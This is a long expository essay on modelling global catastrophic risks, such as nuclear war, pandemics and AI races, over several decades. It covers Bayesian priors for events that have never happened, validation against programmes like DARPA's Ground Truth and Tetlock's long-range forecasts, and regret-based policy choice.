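Models that fit the past about equally well can diverge in later decades, even if policy stays the same. Suppose three accidents have happened in 30 years, one in each decade. One model has a constant accident rate, and another has a rate that doubles every decade. If we set the expected number of accidents over the 30 years to three in both models, the record is only 1.6 times as likely under the constant rate as under the doubling rate. Over the next 30 years, the expected number is three under the constant rate and 24 under the doubling rate.

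World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, has the same problem on a global scale. *Update to limits to growth* compared four of its scenarios with observed data. In the two that fit most closely, industrial and food production stop growing within a decade or so and then decline, but only one of the two ends in collapse. The four scenarios diverge much more after 2020, so they were hard to tell apart using data up to then.

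A larger model doesn't help unless there is also more data to fit it. Srikrishnan and Keller (2018), in *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, simulated people abandoning houses in a flood zone and then tried to recover the model's parameters from its output. A limited record could be too little to estimate even four parameters, and totals for the whole area could be too little to tell whether neighbours influenced each other at all. They recommend adding independent evidence.

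### What near misses can tell us

Near misses are one source of such evidence. Suppose two laboratory accidents happen in a decade. There might have been 20 dangerous failures, of which safeguards stopped 90%, or four, of which they stopped half. If better safeguards stopped 95% of failures instead, the expected number of accidents would fall to 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Both cases produce the same accident record, but we can distinguish them by counting the failures that caused no accident.

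In approximate Bayesian computation, the modeller can add such counts to the summary statistics that the model has to match. Each kind of event needs its own assumption before it says anything about a catastrophe:

| Recorded event | What it can inform | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| False missile alarms | How often alarms occur and how far officials escalate them | Leaders in a severe crisis would treat an alarm as they did in the recorded cases |
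| Outbreaks and laboratory leaks | How often diseases escape, spread and die out | A much deadlier disease would spread and meet a response in similar ways |
| Crises between states | How often crises start and how long they last | The largest crises escalate by the same steps as smaller ones |
| AI incidents and test results | What systems can do and how often safeguards fail | The same failures would occur in more capable systems |

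This last assumption is especially weak for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk as work still to be done.

The estimated frequency of large events can also depend heavily on how it is extrapolated from small ones. Suppose ten outbreaks a century kill more than a million people each, and the number of outbreaks above any given size is inversely proportional to a power of that size. If the exponent is 1, outbreaks at least 800 times as large happen 0.0125 times a century. If it is 0.5, they happen 0.35 times a century, which is 28 times as often. Ten outbreaks are far too few to estimate the exponent reliably for events that large.

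The record of near misses is biased too. Governments hide some of them, which makes the danger look smaller than it is. They also fix some of the faults that near misses expose, so the past rate overstates the present danger.

### Eighty years without the event

We can't estimate directly from near misses how often the final step to catastrophe happens, because the record contains no case of it. There has been no nuclear war in the roughly 80 years since 1945, for example. The simplest estimate, zero wars divided by 80 years, gives an annual risk of zero, which isn't credible.

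Bayesian methods avoid this by starting from a prior. Assume that the probability of war is the same value *p* every year and that the years are independent. The probability of 80 years without a war is then (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. A uniform prior treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the posterior density is 81(1 − *p*)⁸⁰, where the 81 makes the total probability 1. To find the probability of another 50 years without a war, we average (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ over this posterior:

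∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ × 81(1 − *p*)⁸⁰ d*p* = 81/131 = 0.618

The probability of at least one war in the next 50 years is therefore about 38%.

A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Statisticians like it because it gives the same answer whichever scale we use to express the risk. It puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. Under this prior, after *k* years without a war, the estimated probability of one in the next year is 0.5/(*k* + 1), so the probability of avoiding it is (*k* + 0.5)/(*k* + 1). We multiply these for the next 50 years, starting from *k* = 80:

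(80.5/81) × (81.5/82) × … × (129.5/130) = 0.785

The probability of at least one war is now about 21.5%. The data are the same, so the whole difference comes from the prior. Before any data, the uniform prior gives a 1% chance that the yearly risk is below 1%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 6.4%.

Neither prior is a useful way to represent ignorance. For a new technology with no record, the first implies a 98% chance of catastrophe in the next 50 years, and the second implies 92%. A model builder should justify the prior with evidence about similar risks or show the results for several priors.

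The assumption of a constant yearly probability is just as doubtful. If only the last 40 years resemble the present, the two figures rise to 55% and 33%.

A selection effect also complicates the record, because nobody would be here to study it if a catastrophe had killed everyone. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Humanity survives 80 years with probability 92% in the first case and 20% in the second, so the usual calculation raises the probability of the lower risk from 50% to 82%. But anyone able to make the calculation must have survived, whichever risk is correct. If we therefore treat survival as certain, it isn't evidence for either risk, and the probability stays at 50%. Philosophers disagree about whether this correction is right. The effect is much smaller for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, since most potential observers would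 still be alive.

Suppose those 80 years included 40 near misses, all serious false alarms that didn't lead to a launch, and we expect 25 more in the next 50 years. Applying the uniform prior to each alarm instead of each year gives a probability of 1 − 41/66, or about 38% again. Counting alarms that all ended safely hasn't lowered the estimate, but it lets us adjust the estimate when conditions change. For example, if better sensors cut the expected alarms from 25 to 10, the probability falls to about 20%.

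### Finding the inputs that matter

The modeller needs to know which of the many uncertain numbers affect the result most. In the combined example with persistent conduct, the four-decade risk was 31.5%. Raising the probability of regulation from 10% to 90% reduces the risk from 40% to 18%. Raising the chance of catastrophe in an unsafe decade from 5% to 40% increases the risk from 11% to 45%. The second input matters more, but we can't determine its value from records of past events.

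Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two safeguards both fail. Starting from a world where both work, switching off just one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and divides the variation in the outcome among the inputs and their combinations. If each safeguard fails independently half the time, each accounts for a third of the variation by itself, and their combination accounts for the remaining third.

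In *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates*, Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a simulation of foxes hunting bandicoots, with 13 uncertain parameters. They ran each of 650 combinations of parameter values five times, and both species died out in 60% of the runs. The share of grassland open to human hunters had the largest effect, but a model that added up the separate effects of all the parameters explained only 43% of the variation.

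A decision tree then showed that when hunters could use more than about 31% of the grassland, the outcome depended heavily on the hunting quota, and both species usually died out if the quota was above 18%. Thresholds like these would be more useful for a catastrophe platform than a ranking of inputs, because a policy could aim to keep the world on the safe side of them.

Chance mattered more in the region where the species could coexist. Even a perfect prediction from the parameters would match only about 90% of individual runs there, compared with 95% over the full range. Saves and colleagues also trained a neural network as a surrogate for this region. It predicted 80% of runs correctly, with most of its errors near the boundary between coexistence and the loss of the foxes. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that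 using a surrogate for sensitivity analysis adds uncertainty because of the surrogate's own errors.

Sensitivity analysis depends on the ranges the modeller chooses. An input given too narrow a range will seem unimportant, and a cause missing from the model can't appear in the results.

### Parameters that drift

A parameter estimated from past data may change over the coming decades. The modeller can let it drift, for instance by having an accident rate move randomly up or down by about 10% a year. If the rate is exactly 1% today, its 95% range after 30 years is about 0.3% to 2.9%. A forecast that holds the rate at 1% would leave out this uncertainty.

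The size of the drift is an assumption, although a long record can help to estimate it. Random drift describes gradual change better than a sudden break, such as a new weapon or the end of a treaty. For a break, the modeller needs a separate scenario with its own parameters.

Drift also affects the neural methods, because a network trained on simulations of one period can give wrong estimates when the rules change. In *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, Zhang, Li and Tang (2026) tried updating a trained network with a limited number of new simulations instead of starting again. This reduced computation in some settings, but none of their four ways of updating was consistently more accurate. Updating also requires the modeller to know the new rules well enough to simulate them.

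### Using several models

An ensemble is a set of models with different structures, used to answer the same question. A platform might include one race model where restraint can't reduce the danger and another where it can, as in the work of Tan and of Fudenberg and Koh. The modeller fits each one to the same record and compares their forecasts. If the forecasts support the same policy, the recommendation is less likely to depend on one doubtful arrow or rule.

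Averaging the forecasts can hide how much they differ. If we start with equal confidence in the constant and doubling accident models, updating on the record gives them weights of about 61% and 39%. The constant model forecasts three accidents over the next 30 years and the doubling model forecasts 24, so the weighted average is 11. A government that prepared for 11 accidents would be badly prepared whichever model was right.

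The weights can also depend on how many versions of each design people happened to build. Suppose eight models are variants of one design and give a risk of 2%, while two models of another design give 20%. Weighting all ten models equally gives an average of 5.6%, but weighting the two designs equally gives 11%.

Models can also agree because they share a mistake. If every model in the ensemble leaves out deliberate nuclear war, their forecasts may be similar but too low. The builder should look for models from teams with different assumptions, and list the pathways to catastrophe that none of them includes.

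## Testing the model against known outcomes

Validation means testing whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use, against evidence not used to build it. A good fit to the historical record is not enough, because several models can fit the same record and make different predictions. Nobody can validate a model of global catastrophe directly, but a team can run several weaker checks.

### Four kinds of check

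| Check | What it asks | Is it possible for a catastrophe decades away? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Does the program do what its description says? | Yes |
| Parts | Does each component match data on the process it represents? | For ordinary events such as false alarms and small outbreaks, but not for the final steps |
| Past patterns | If we start the whole model at an earlier date, does it produce something like what followed? | Yes, but only for periods without a catastrophe |
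| Unseen events | Do its forecasts come true? | For events in the next few years, but not for the catastrophe |

To check the code, the team runs cases with known answers. A constant 1% yearly risk should give a 26% risk over 30 years, and forty simulated laboratories that never announce a result should never cut their testing. A stronger check is to have a second team rebuild the program from its written description and see if it gets the same results. But a program can pass all these tests even if one of its assumptions is false.

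A modeller can check one part of the model by fitting it to some of the data and testing its predictions against the rest. For example, the modeller could estimate the rate of false missile alarms from American records for 1977 to 1980 and see how well that rate predicts the number of false alarms from 1981 to 1983. No such data exist for the step from a limited nuclear exchange to all-out war.

Reproducing past patterns is harder to do fairly. A team could start the model in 1990, give it only the information available then, and run it to 2026. But the team already knows about the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, and may have added banks and airports to the model for that reason.

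Forecasting unseen events avoids this problem, but it provides almost no evidence about a rare event. Suppose one model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next 30 years and another gives 1%. Thirty years without a catastrophe would be only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely under the second model as under the first.

A platform's forecasts can therefore be tested only on other events. Several programmes have already tested similar methods in this way.

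### Ground Truth: societies with known causes

DARPA's Ground Truth programme tested social scientists on simulated societies, where the organisers knew all the causes because programmers had written them. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science* (Naugle, Krofcheck et al., 2022) reports the results. Four teams built the societies, which covered urban life, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. Separate research teams then studied them by requesting data and running experiments, without seeing the code.

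The research teams had to explain each society by drawing a diagram of its variables and causal links, predict what would happen in it, and prescribe actions that would bring about a desired result. They repeated all three tasks in three phases, as the organisers varied the societies' complexity and made more data available.

The organisers scored the diagrams for precision, the share of reported links that were real, and recall, the share of real links that a team found. If a society has 100 causal links and a team reports 50, of which 10 are real, its precision is 0.20 and its recall is 0.10. The two main teams, led by the University of Chicago and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, had these scores:

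| Task | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Precision for variables | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Explain | Recall for variables | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Explain | Precision for causal links | 0 | 0.43 |
| Explain | Recall for causal links | 0 | 0.27 |
| Predict | Share of predictions within the acceptable range | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Prescribe | Share of prescriptions within the acceptable range | 0.25 | 1.00 |

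Even in the best case, more than half the causal links a team reported were false, and the team missed nearly three-quarters of the real ones. This was partly because the teams overlooked many variables and so couldn't find the links to them.

The geopolitical society is the most relevant to a catastrophe platform. In the first two phases, none of the links that the Chicago team reported was real. The Johns Hopkins team did better, with a precision of 0.07 to 0.14 and a recall of 0.13 to 0.27. Both teams also made predictions and prescriptions for this society, but the organisers could not score them because of a problem with the simulation's results.

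Naugle and colleagues found no significant correlation between any measure of the data a team collected and its performance. The programme also tested more directly whether extra data helped. A third team, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, drew diagrams first from the two main teams' data and then from all the data the simulations had generated. With the full data, its scores improved or stayed the same for disaster response and geopolitical conflict, got worse on every measure for financial governance, and were mixed for urban life.

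This is weak evidence that data don't matter. Two teams, three scored societies and three phases give only 18 prediction results, too few to detect a modest effect. The phases also differed in several ways at once. The teams even tended to do better on more complex societies, probably because they could build on what they had learned in earlier phases.

The sample is also too small to show whether understanding causes better leads to better predictions. On its own, the quality of a team's diagram explained only 1% of the variation in its predictions, but the teams said their prediction methods had largely ignored the diagrams. Diagram quality seemed to matter much more for prescriptions when combined with other factors. However, that analysis used four factors chosen from 22 candidates to explain 18 results, so a pattern could easily appear by chance.

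In 16 of the 18 cases, a team's prescriptions scored higher than its predictions. In the second phase of the urban society, for example, only 4% of the Johns Hopkins team's predictions were acceptable, but all its prescriptions were. The acceptable ranges may have been easier to hit for prescriptions. A team can also choose a good policy without forecasting well if the policy works under many conditions. A platform's forecasts and policy advice should therefore be tested separately.

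Unlike these teams, the builders of a catastrophe platform could use established theory and specialists' knowledge. But they could not run experiments on the world and would have far less data on the events that matter. Before trusting their methods, they could test them with a small Ground Truth exercise of their own, in which one group writes a simulated world with a known pathway to catastrophe and another tries to reconstruct that pathway from a partial record.

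### Senturion in Iraq

Senturion, a political simulation that the US National Defense University began testing in 2002, combined agents with game theory and produced forecasts about real crises. *Senturion* (Abdollahian, Baranick and colleagues, 2006) explains how it works. Experts list the people and groups with a stake in an issue and give each a position on a scale, a level of influence and a rating for how much it cares. In each round, the software finds the position with the most support and estimates how each agent sees the others. It then works out who will make proposals to whom and who will change position. The rounds stop when no agent expects to gain from further discussion.

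The first study covered the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and its aftermath. Senturion forecast that the regime would change quickly, that violent resistance would persist, and that Sunni and Shiite opponents of the United States would increasingly cooperate. It also forecast that Ahmed Chalabi, an Iraqi politician whom Washington had sponsored, would not remain an ally, and that capturing Saddam Hussein would not reduce the violence. Abdollahian and colleagues report that these forecasts were accurate and that many analysts had disagreed with them beforehand.

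Senturion overestimated European governments' willingness to support American operations. Abdollahian and colleagues blame the inputs, which treated France and Germany as single agents and so left out the domestic politics that constrained their leaders. Their explanation is plausible, but they found it after the forecasts had failed. A platform that represents each nuclear power as one player could have the same flaw.

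Abdollahian and colleagues also list nine forecasts for the Iraqi election of January 2005. They say the outcome was unclear for the forecast about the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and partly unclear for the one about support from France, Germany and Russia. At least five forecasts predicted no change, for instance that insurgents would keep attacking and that Kurds would keep supporting the election. A rule of always predicting no change would have got these right too, but Abdollahian and colleagues don't compare Senturion with it.

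The software's policy advice is even harder to judge, because nobody tried the troop increases it assessed. It indicated that 50% more coalition troops would have won over neutral Iraqis and some opponents of the election, and that doubling the force would have achieved less. Two of the four authors were also executives of Sentia Group, the company behind the software. The paper cites American defence officials who judged the Iraq test a success, but it doesn't give an overall accuracy rate.

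Abdollahian and colleagues put Senturion's forecasting horizon at about two years, because by then an outside shock has probably changed which people and groups matter. A 30-year simulation would need 15 such periods, each starting from the previous one's forecast. If, for illustration, each period had an 80% chance of staying close to reality, the chance that all 15 would do so is only 3.5%.

Some totals, such as the number of crises in a decade, may be more predictable than the individuals behind them. A multi-decade model therefore shouldn't rely on the fate of particular leaders. Modelers could generate leaders at random and look for results that hold across many sets of them.

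### Bueno de Mesquita's 90%

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed an earlier model of the same general kind, which became famous for a claimed accuracy of 90%. The figure comes from Stanley Feder's evaluations, which covered more than 1,700 cases in the CIA's work. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita writes that the figure's exact meaning is less clear than he would like, because most published assessments don't explain how accuracy was measured.

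One critic noted that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that this figure counts only whether a forecast pointed in the right direction. According to Feder, the model was exactly right in about 60% of cases, and the analysts were exactly right half as often. If so, the model made the analysts' judgements more precise, but the 90% figure isn't evidence of that.

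Outsiders could not easily check Bueno de Mesquita's model because his former firm owned the code. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith tried to rebuild it from his publications, where they found errors and gaps. They tested their version on two of his published examples. It largely reproduced his results for the 1994 example, a European negotiation over how many years to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars, but its results for the 1997 example were very different from his.

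The rebuilt model was sensitive to *Q*, the probability that the status quo will continue if one player doesn't challenge another. Bueno de Mesquita's papers used both 1 and 0.5 for *Q*, and changing it from 1 to 0.5 altered which countries expected to gain from a confrontation.

The forecast also kept changing as the simulated bargaining continued. In the car example, the central forecast of the delay was 8.4 years after one round, 9.9 after the second to fifth rounds, 7.4 after the sixth and 9.6 after the eighth. The actual delay was 8.8 years, so the forecast's accuracy depended on when the simulation stopped. Scholz and colleagues concluded that it would be premature to adopt the model for developing software agents. Some of these faults may come from their reconstruction of the model, which nobody could rule out without the original code.

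A much simpler method for the car example is to average the countries' initial positions, weighted by their influence and how much they cared. That gives 7.4 years, an error of 1.4 years. Bueno de Mesquita's published forecasts were both closer, at 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks went on slightly longer. This favours his model, but it is only one case.

His 2011 paper makes the same comparison on many European Union decisions. It also introduces a new model that adds an estimate of each player's resolve, meaning how firmly the player will hold its position. The table gives each method's median and then mean error, in percentage points, when all players have equal influence.

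| Issues | New model | Old model | Weighted average of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with data on resolve | 7.7; 8.9 | 18.5; 21.5 | 12.5; 11.8 |
| 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 8.2; 16.9 | 10.0; 29.4 | 8.6; 19.4 |
| 111 new issues | 12.9; 23.4 | 20.0; 31.1 | 14.5; 23.8 |
| All 162 in the larger data set | 12.7; 22.8 | 20.5; 30.2 | 14.4; 22.5 |

The old model, the one with the 90% claim, did worse than the weighted average in every row. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the test is unfair because European governments negotiate repeatedly and trade votes, whereas he designed his models for disputes where players may use coercion. He considers the 37 issues without an existing policy closer to such disputes, but the old model did worse than the average on those too.

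The new model did clearly better than the average only on the nine issues with data on resolve. When he gave every player on those issues the same middling resolve, the model's median error doubled to 16, worse than the average's 12.5. The improvement therefore seems to depend heavily on expert judgement of resolve, which he could test on only nine issues. He also already knew the outcomes of all these issues, so these were not forecasts.

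A catastrophe platform should predict known outcomes better than simple rules such as averages before anyone trusts its more complex parts. For a treaty negotiation, the comparison could be a weighted average of governments' opening positions. For a yearly accident count, it could be the average of the past ten years. If the platform can't beat these on decisions that take a few months or years, we have little reason to trust its account of bargaining in 2050.

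### Forecasts during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic gave modellers a rare chance to check forecasts of a global emergency against new data every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 27 models that regularly forecast deaths. About two-thirds of them were more accurate than a baseline that held weekly deaths at their latest level. An ensemble that combined models from dozens of groups was the most consistently accurate. Errors were three to five times as large in forecasts made 20 weeks ahead as in those made one week ahead.

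These models had a great advantage over a catastrophe platform, because the disease was already spreading and modelers could correct them every week. Even so, a third of them failed to beat the baseline. The results support using an ensemble, but not trusting a detailed forecast of events 20 years ahead.

Many pandemic models produced scenarios instead of forecasts. In March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London used a simulation of individuals to estimate that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor the public changed their behaviour (*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*). Governments and the public did change their behaviour, so the lower death tolls that followed don't show whether the estimates were right.

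Most of a catastrophe platform's output would have the same problem, since it would describe what happens under policies that governments may never adopt. A partial solution is to save the exact version of the model that produced each projection. Years later, the team can enter the policies that governments actually chose, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the results with what happened.

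### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Evidence on longer horizons is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that most arguments on the subject rely on anecdotes, with each side listing past forecasts that support its view. A proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce results.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997 against what happened. Both groups estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated which borders would change.

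The scores in the table are Brier scores. Each is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The "average rate" rule gives every case the same probability, the share of cases in which change occurred. The rule is hard to beat because nobody could have known that share in advance.

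| Topic and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a probability of 72% where a country became a declared nuclear power and 9% where it didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. For borders, specialist knowledge made no difference, and at 25 years both groups were only slightly more accurate than a forecast using the average rate.

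This result may well not generalise. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as calm. Only three countries on their lists became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists. A commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, notes that if medium-term forecasting in geopolitics is possible at all, it should be possible here.

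A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how often forecasters gave a randomly chosen case of change a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without change. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists did so 97% of the time and the others 89%. The article suggests that the scores were this high partly because the questions were easy and partly because the forecasters were unusually gifted.

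A multi-decade model could therefore reasonably use specialists' estimates of slow-changing conditions, such as which countries are able and willing to build nuclear weapons. The same study gives much less support to their estimates of sudden events. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No such use occurred, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007.

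We can test the model against only one history. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, the true risk of nuclear war in that period could have been 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there is a 28% chance that 25 years pass without a war.

The choice of scoring rule also matters for rare events. Suppose an event's true probability is 1%, and one model estimates 1% while another estimates 0.1%. The second model's estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but its expected Brier score is less than 1% worse. Logarithmic scoring takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and under this rule the second model's expected score is 25% worse. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes a forecaster who nearly ruled out something that then happened.

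A forecaster can also score well with bad reasoning. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, one forecaster in 1997 gives North Korea's government a 20% chance of surviving for ten years, and a 90% chance of building a nuclear weapon if it does. Another reverses the two numbers. Both put the chance that the government survives and builds a weapon at 18%, but they would disagree about which policies to adopt. A platform should therefore publish forecasts of the intermediate steps, so that others can score each one.

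### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, asked 169 people to forecast both long-term catastrophes and events that researchers could score within a few years. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

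The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Their short-term records therefore don't help in choosing between 6% and 1% for extinction, and a multi-decade model that uses such estimates should be run with both.

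Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. A platform that used the 2022 forecasts would have had capable AI systems arrive too late, which would also have delayed every event that depends on them.

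Three years of test scores are weak evidence that the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction risk is also too low. That risk depends on much more than the speed of AI progress, including how well safeguards work and whether governments cooperate, and the scores provide little information about those factors.

Short-term questions are still the best way to catch a faulty model early. Suppose a platform gives a 5% chance to each of 100 independent events over the next two years, such as a laboratory leak in a particular country or the collapse of a particular treaty. If 12 of them happen, its probabilities are almost certainly too low, because if they were accurate, there would be less than a 1% chance of 12 or more events happening. The team could then correct the faulty parts, but it would still have no test of the steps that turn a leak or a broken treaty into a global catastrophe.

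## Using the results to choose between policies

Governments have to choose between policies even though no test can confirm a platform's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. To do so, they need to know which policy leaves less risk, and a model can sometimes rank policies correctly even when its estimate of the total risk is badly wrong.

In the combined example with persistent conduct, the risk of catastrophe over four decades is 11% if an unsafe decade has a 5% chance of catastrophe, and 45% if it has a 40% chance. Making regulation certain cuts these figures to 7% and 21%. The risk estimate is uncertain by a factor of four, but making regulation certain reduces it in both cases.

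The overall probability of catastrophe is the simulation's weakest output because an error in any input can distort it, and because it doesn't show how much each policy would reduce the risk. A 1% risk is a good reason to adopt a cheap policy that would halve it, while a 10% risk gives no reason to prefer one policy to another if none of them can change it.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for finding policies that do reasonably well across many possible futures. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013), Lempert, Popper and colleagues contrast it with planning for a single best-estimate future. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), the method helps when people don't know or can't agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. RAND uses it for planning water supplies, energy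 and coastal protection.

For a catastrophe platform, the steps would be:

1. List the policies, the outcome to measure, and the main doubts, including doubts about the model's structure.
2. Simulate every policy under every version of the model.
3. Find the conditions in which each policy does badly.
4. Redesign the policies to do better in those conditions, and simulate them again.
5. Show decision-makers the trade-offs that remain.

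Suppose a government can either sign a treaty with its rival to slow down AI development or spend the same money on preparing for accidents. It tests both policies in three models similar to those of Fudenberg and Koh, Han and colleagues, and Tan. The table gives invented probabilities of catastrophe by 2056. A policy's regret in each model is its probability of catastrophe minus that of the better policy, in percentage points.

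| Model structure | Risk with treaty | Risk with preparation | Regret: treaty | Regret: preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals watch and respond to each other | 4% | 10% | 0 | 6 |
| Developers copy the most successful | 6% | 12% | 0 | 6 |
| Race ends in one irreversible sprint | 20% | 11% | 9 | 0 |
| Average risk; largest regret | 10% | 11% | 9 | 6 |

The treaty has the lower average risk, but preparation has the smaller worst-case regret. A government that mainly wants to avoid a large mistake would choose preparation.

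The treaty does badly in the sprint model because the rival can break it secretly while the government has slowed down and prepared little. An obvious change is to add inspections and some preparation to the treaty. If this combined policy has risks of 5%, 7% and 13% in the three models, its average risk is 8.3% and its largest regret is 2 points. It beats both original policies on both measures, although it costs more.

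The table also shows that the choice between the two original policies depends on *w*, the probability that the sprint model is right. The treaty is better by 6 points in the first two models and worse by 9 in the sprint model, so the policies are equally good when 6 × (1 − *w*) = 9 × *w*, which gives *w* = 40%. Two advisers who put *w* at 5% and 30% can therefore agree that the treaty has the lower expected risk. If their estimates are 30% and 50%, they will favor different policies, and the disagreement they need to resolve is how likely the sprint model is to be right.

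### The case for expected value

Unlike expected-value reasoning, the regret rule doesn't depend on how probable each model is. If the sprint model has a probability of 5% and the other two have 47.5% each, the expected risk is 5.8% with the treaty and 11% with preparation. The regret rule still selects preparation, even though its expected risk is nearly twice as high.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which policy the regret rule selects. Suppose the government could also stop its own AI development completely, with a risk of 0% in the first model and 30% in the other two. The largest regret for preparation rises from 6 to 10, because the best result in the first model is now 0%. The treaty's largest regret is still 9, so the rule now ranks the treaty above preparation. Adding an option never reverses the order of two policies ranked by expected value.

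Modellers who avoid explicit probabilities still make judgements about them. Leaving out a fourth model, for example, in effect gives it a probability of zero. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates of likelihood and harm can't support real trade-offs. For instance, a ranking may show that the treaty is better than preparation, but not whether either is a better use of the money than malaria treatment.

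The argument against using expected value is that the probabilities may be close to guesses. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance, eight. Nobody could use a platform to tell these probabilities apart, yet they could lead to very different budgets.

Expected value is the better guide when there are enough records to estimate the probabilities, as with ordinary false alarms. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) argues that trying to make predictions without such support can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. A platform can serve both approaches by reporting each policy's regrets and the probability at which the preferred policy changes.

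### What to find out first

The value of information is the improvement we can expect from learning something before we decide. With equal weights on the three models, the government's best choice between the two original policies is the treaty, with a risk of 10%. If it could first learn which model was right, it would choose the better policy in each case, for an average risk of (4 + 6 + 11)/3 = 7%. Knowing the right model would therefore reduce the expected risk by 3 percentage points.

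Real research is less reliable. Suppose a study tests whether the sprint model is right and gives the correct answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. If the result points to a sprint, the probability of the sprint model rises to 67% and the government switches to preparation; otherwise it keeps the treaty. The average risk falls to 8.4%, so the study is worth 1.6 points. A study that is correct only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even a result pointing to a sprint would raise the probability to just 38%, below the 40% needed to change the decision.

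An input that strongly affects the estimate of total risk may not be worth studying when choosing between policies. If the models leave out natural disasters that would add the same amount to the risk under every policy, somewhere between 0 and 15 points, learning the exact figure could greatly change the estimate but would not change the choice of policy. Sensitivity analysis should therefore measure how each input affects the difference between policies, as well as the total risk.

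A better policy can also make research less valuable. If the combined policy is available, with its average risk of 8.3%, even perfect knowledge would lower average risk by only 1.3 percentage points.

### Early warnings

An early-warning indicator is something observable that tends to appear before a catastrophe, early enough for a response. Suppose a platform produces 10,000 simulated histories, of which 1,000 end in catastrophe. Large, unexplained purchases of computing hardware appear at least two years before the catastrophe in 800 of those 1,000 histories, and in 900 of the other 9,000. A government that sees such purchases should put the chance of catastrophe at 800/1,700, or 47%.

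That figure depends on the headline probability. If the risk is 1% rather than 10%, the same warning raises it only to 7.5%. But the warning multiplies the odds of catastrophe by eight in both cases, so the platform should report that factor.

The government must also be able to act in time. A two-year warning is little help if the response is a treaty that takes five years to negotiate. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the capacity and resources to act early and scale up their response, under rules that adapt quickly to changing conditions. At 7.5%, for example, the government might order inspections, and restrict development only if these found something. The indicator will become less reliable if rivals learn what the government is watching and hide it.

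### Open problems in AI risk modelling

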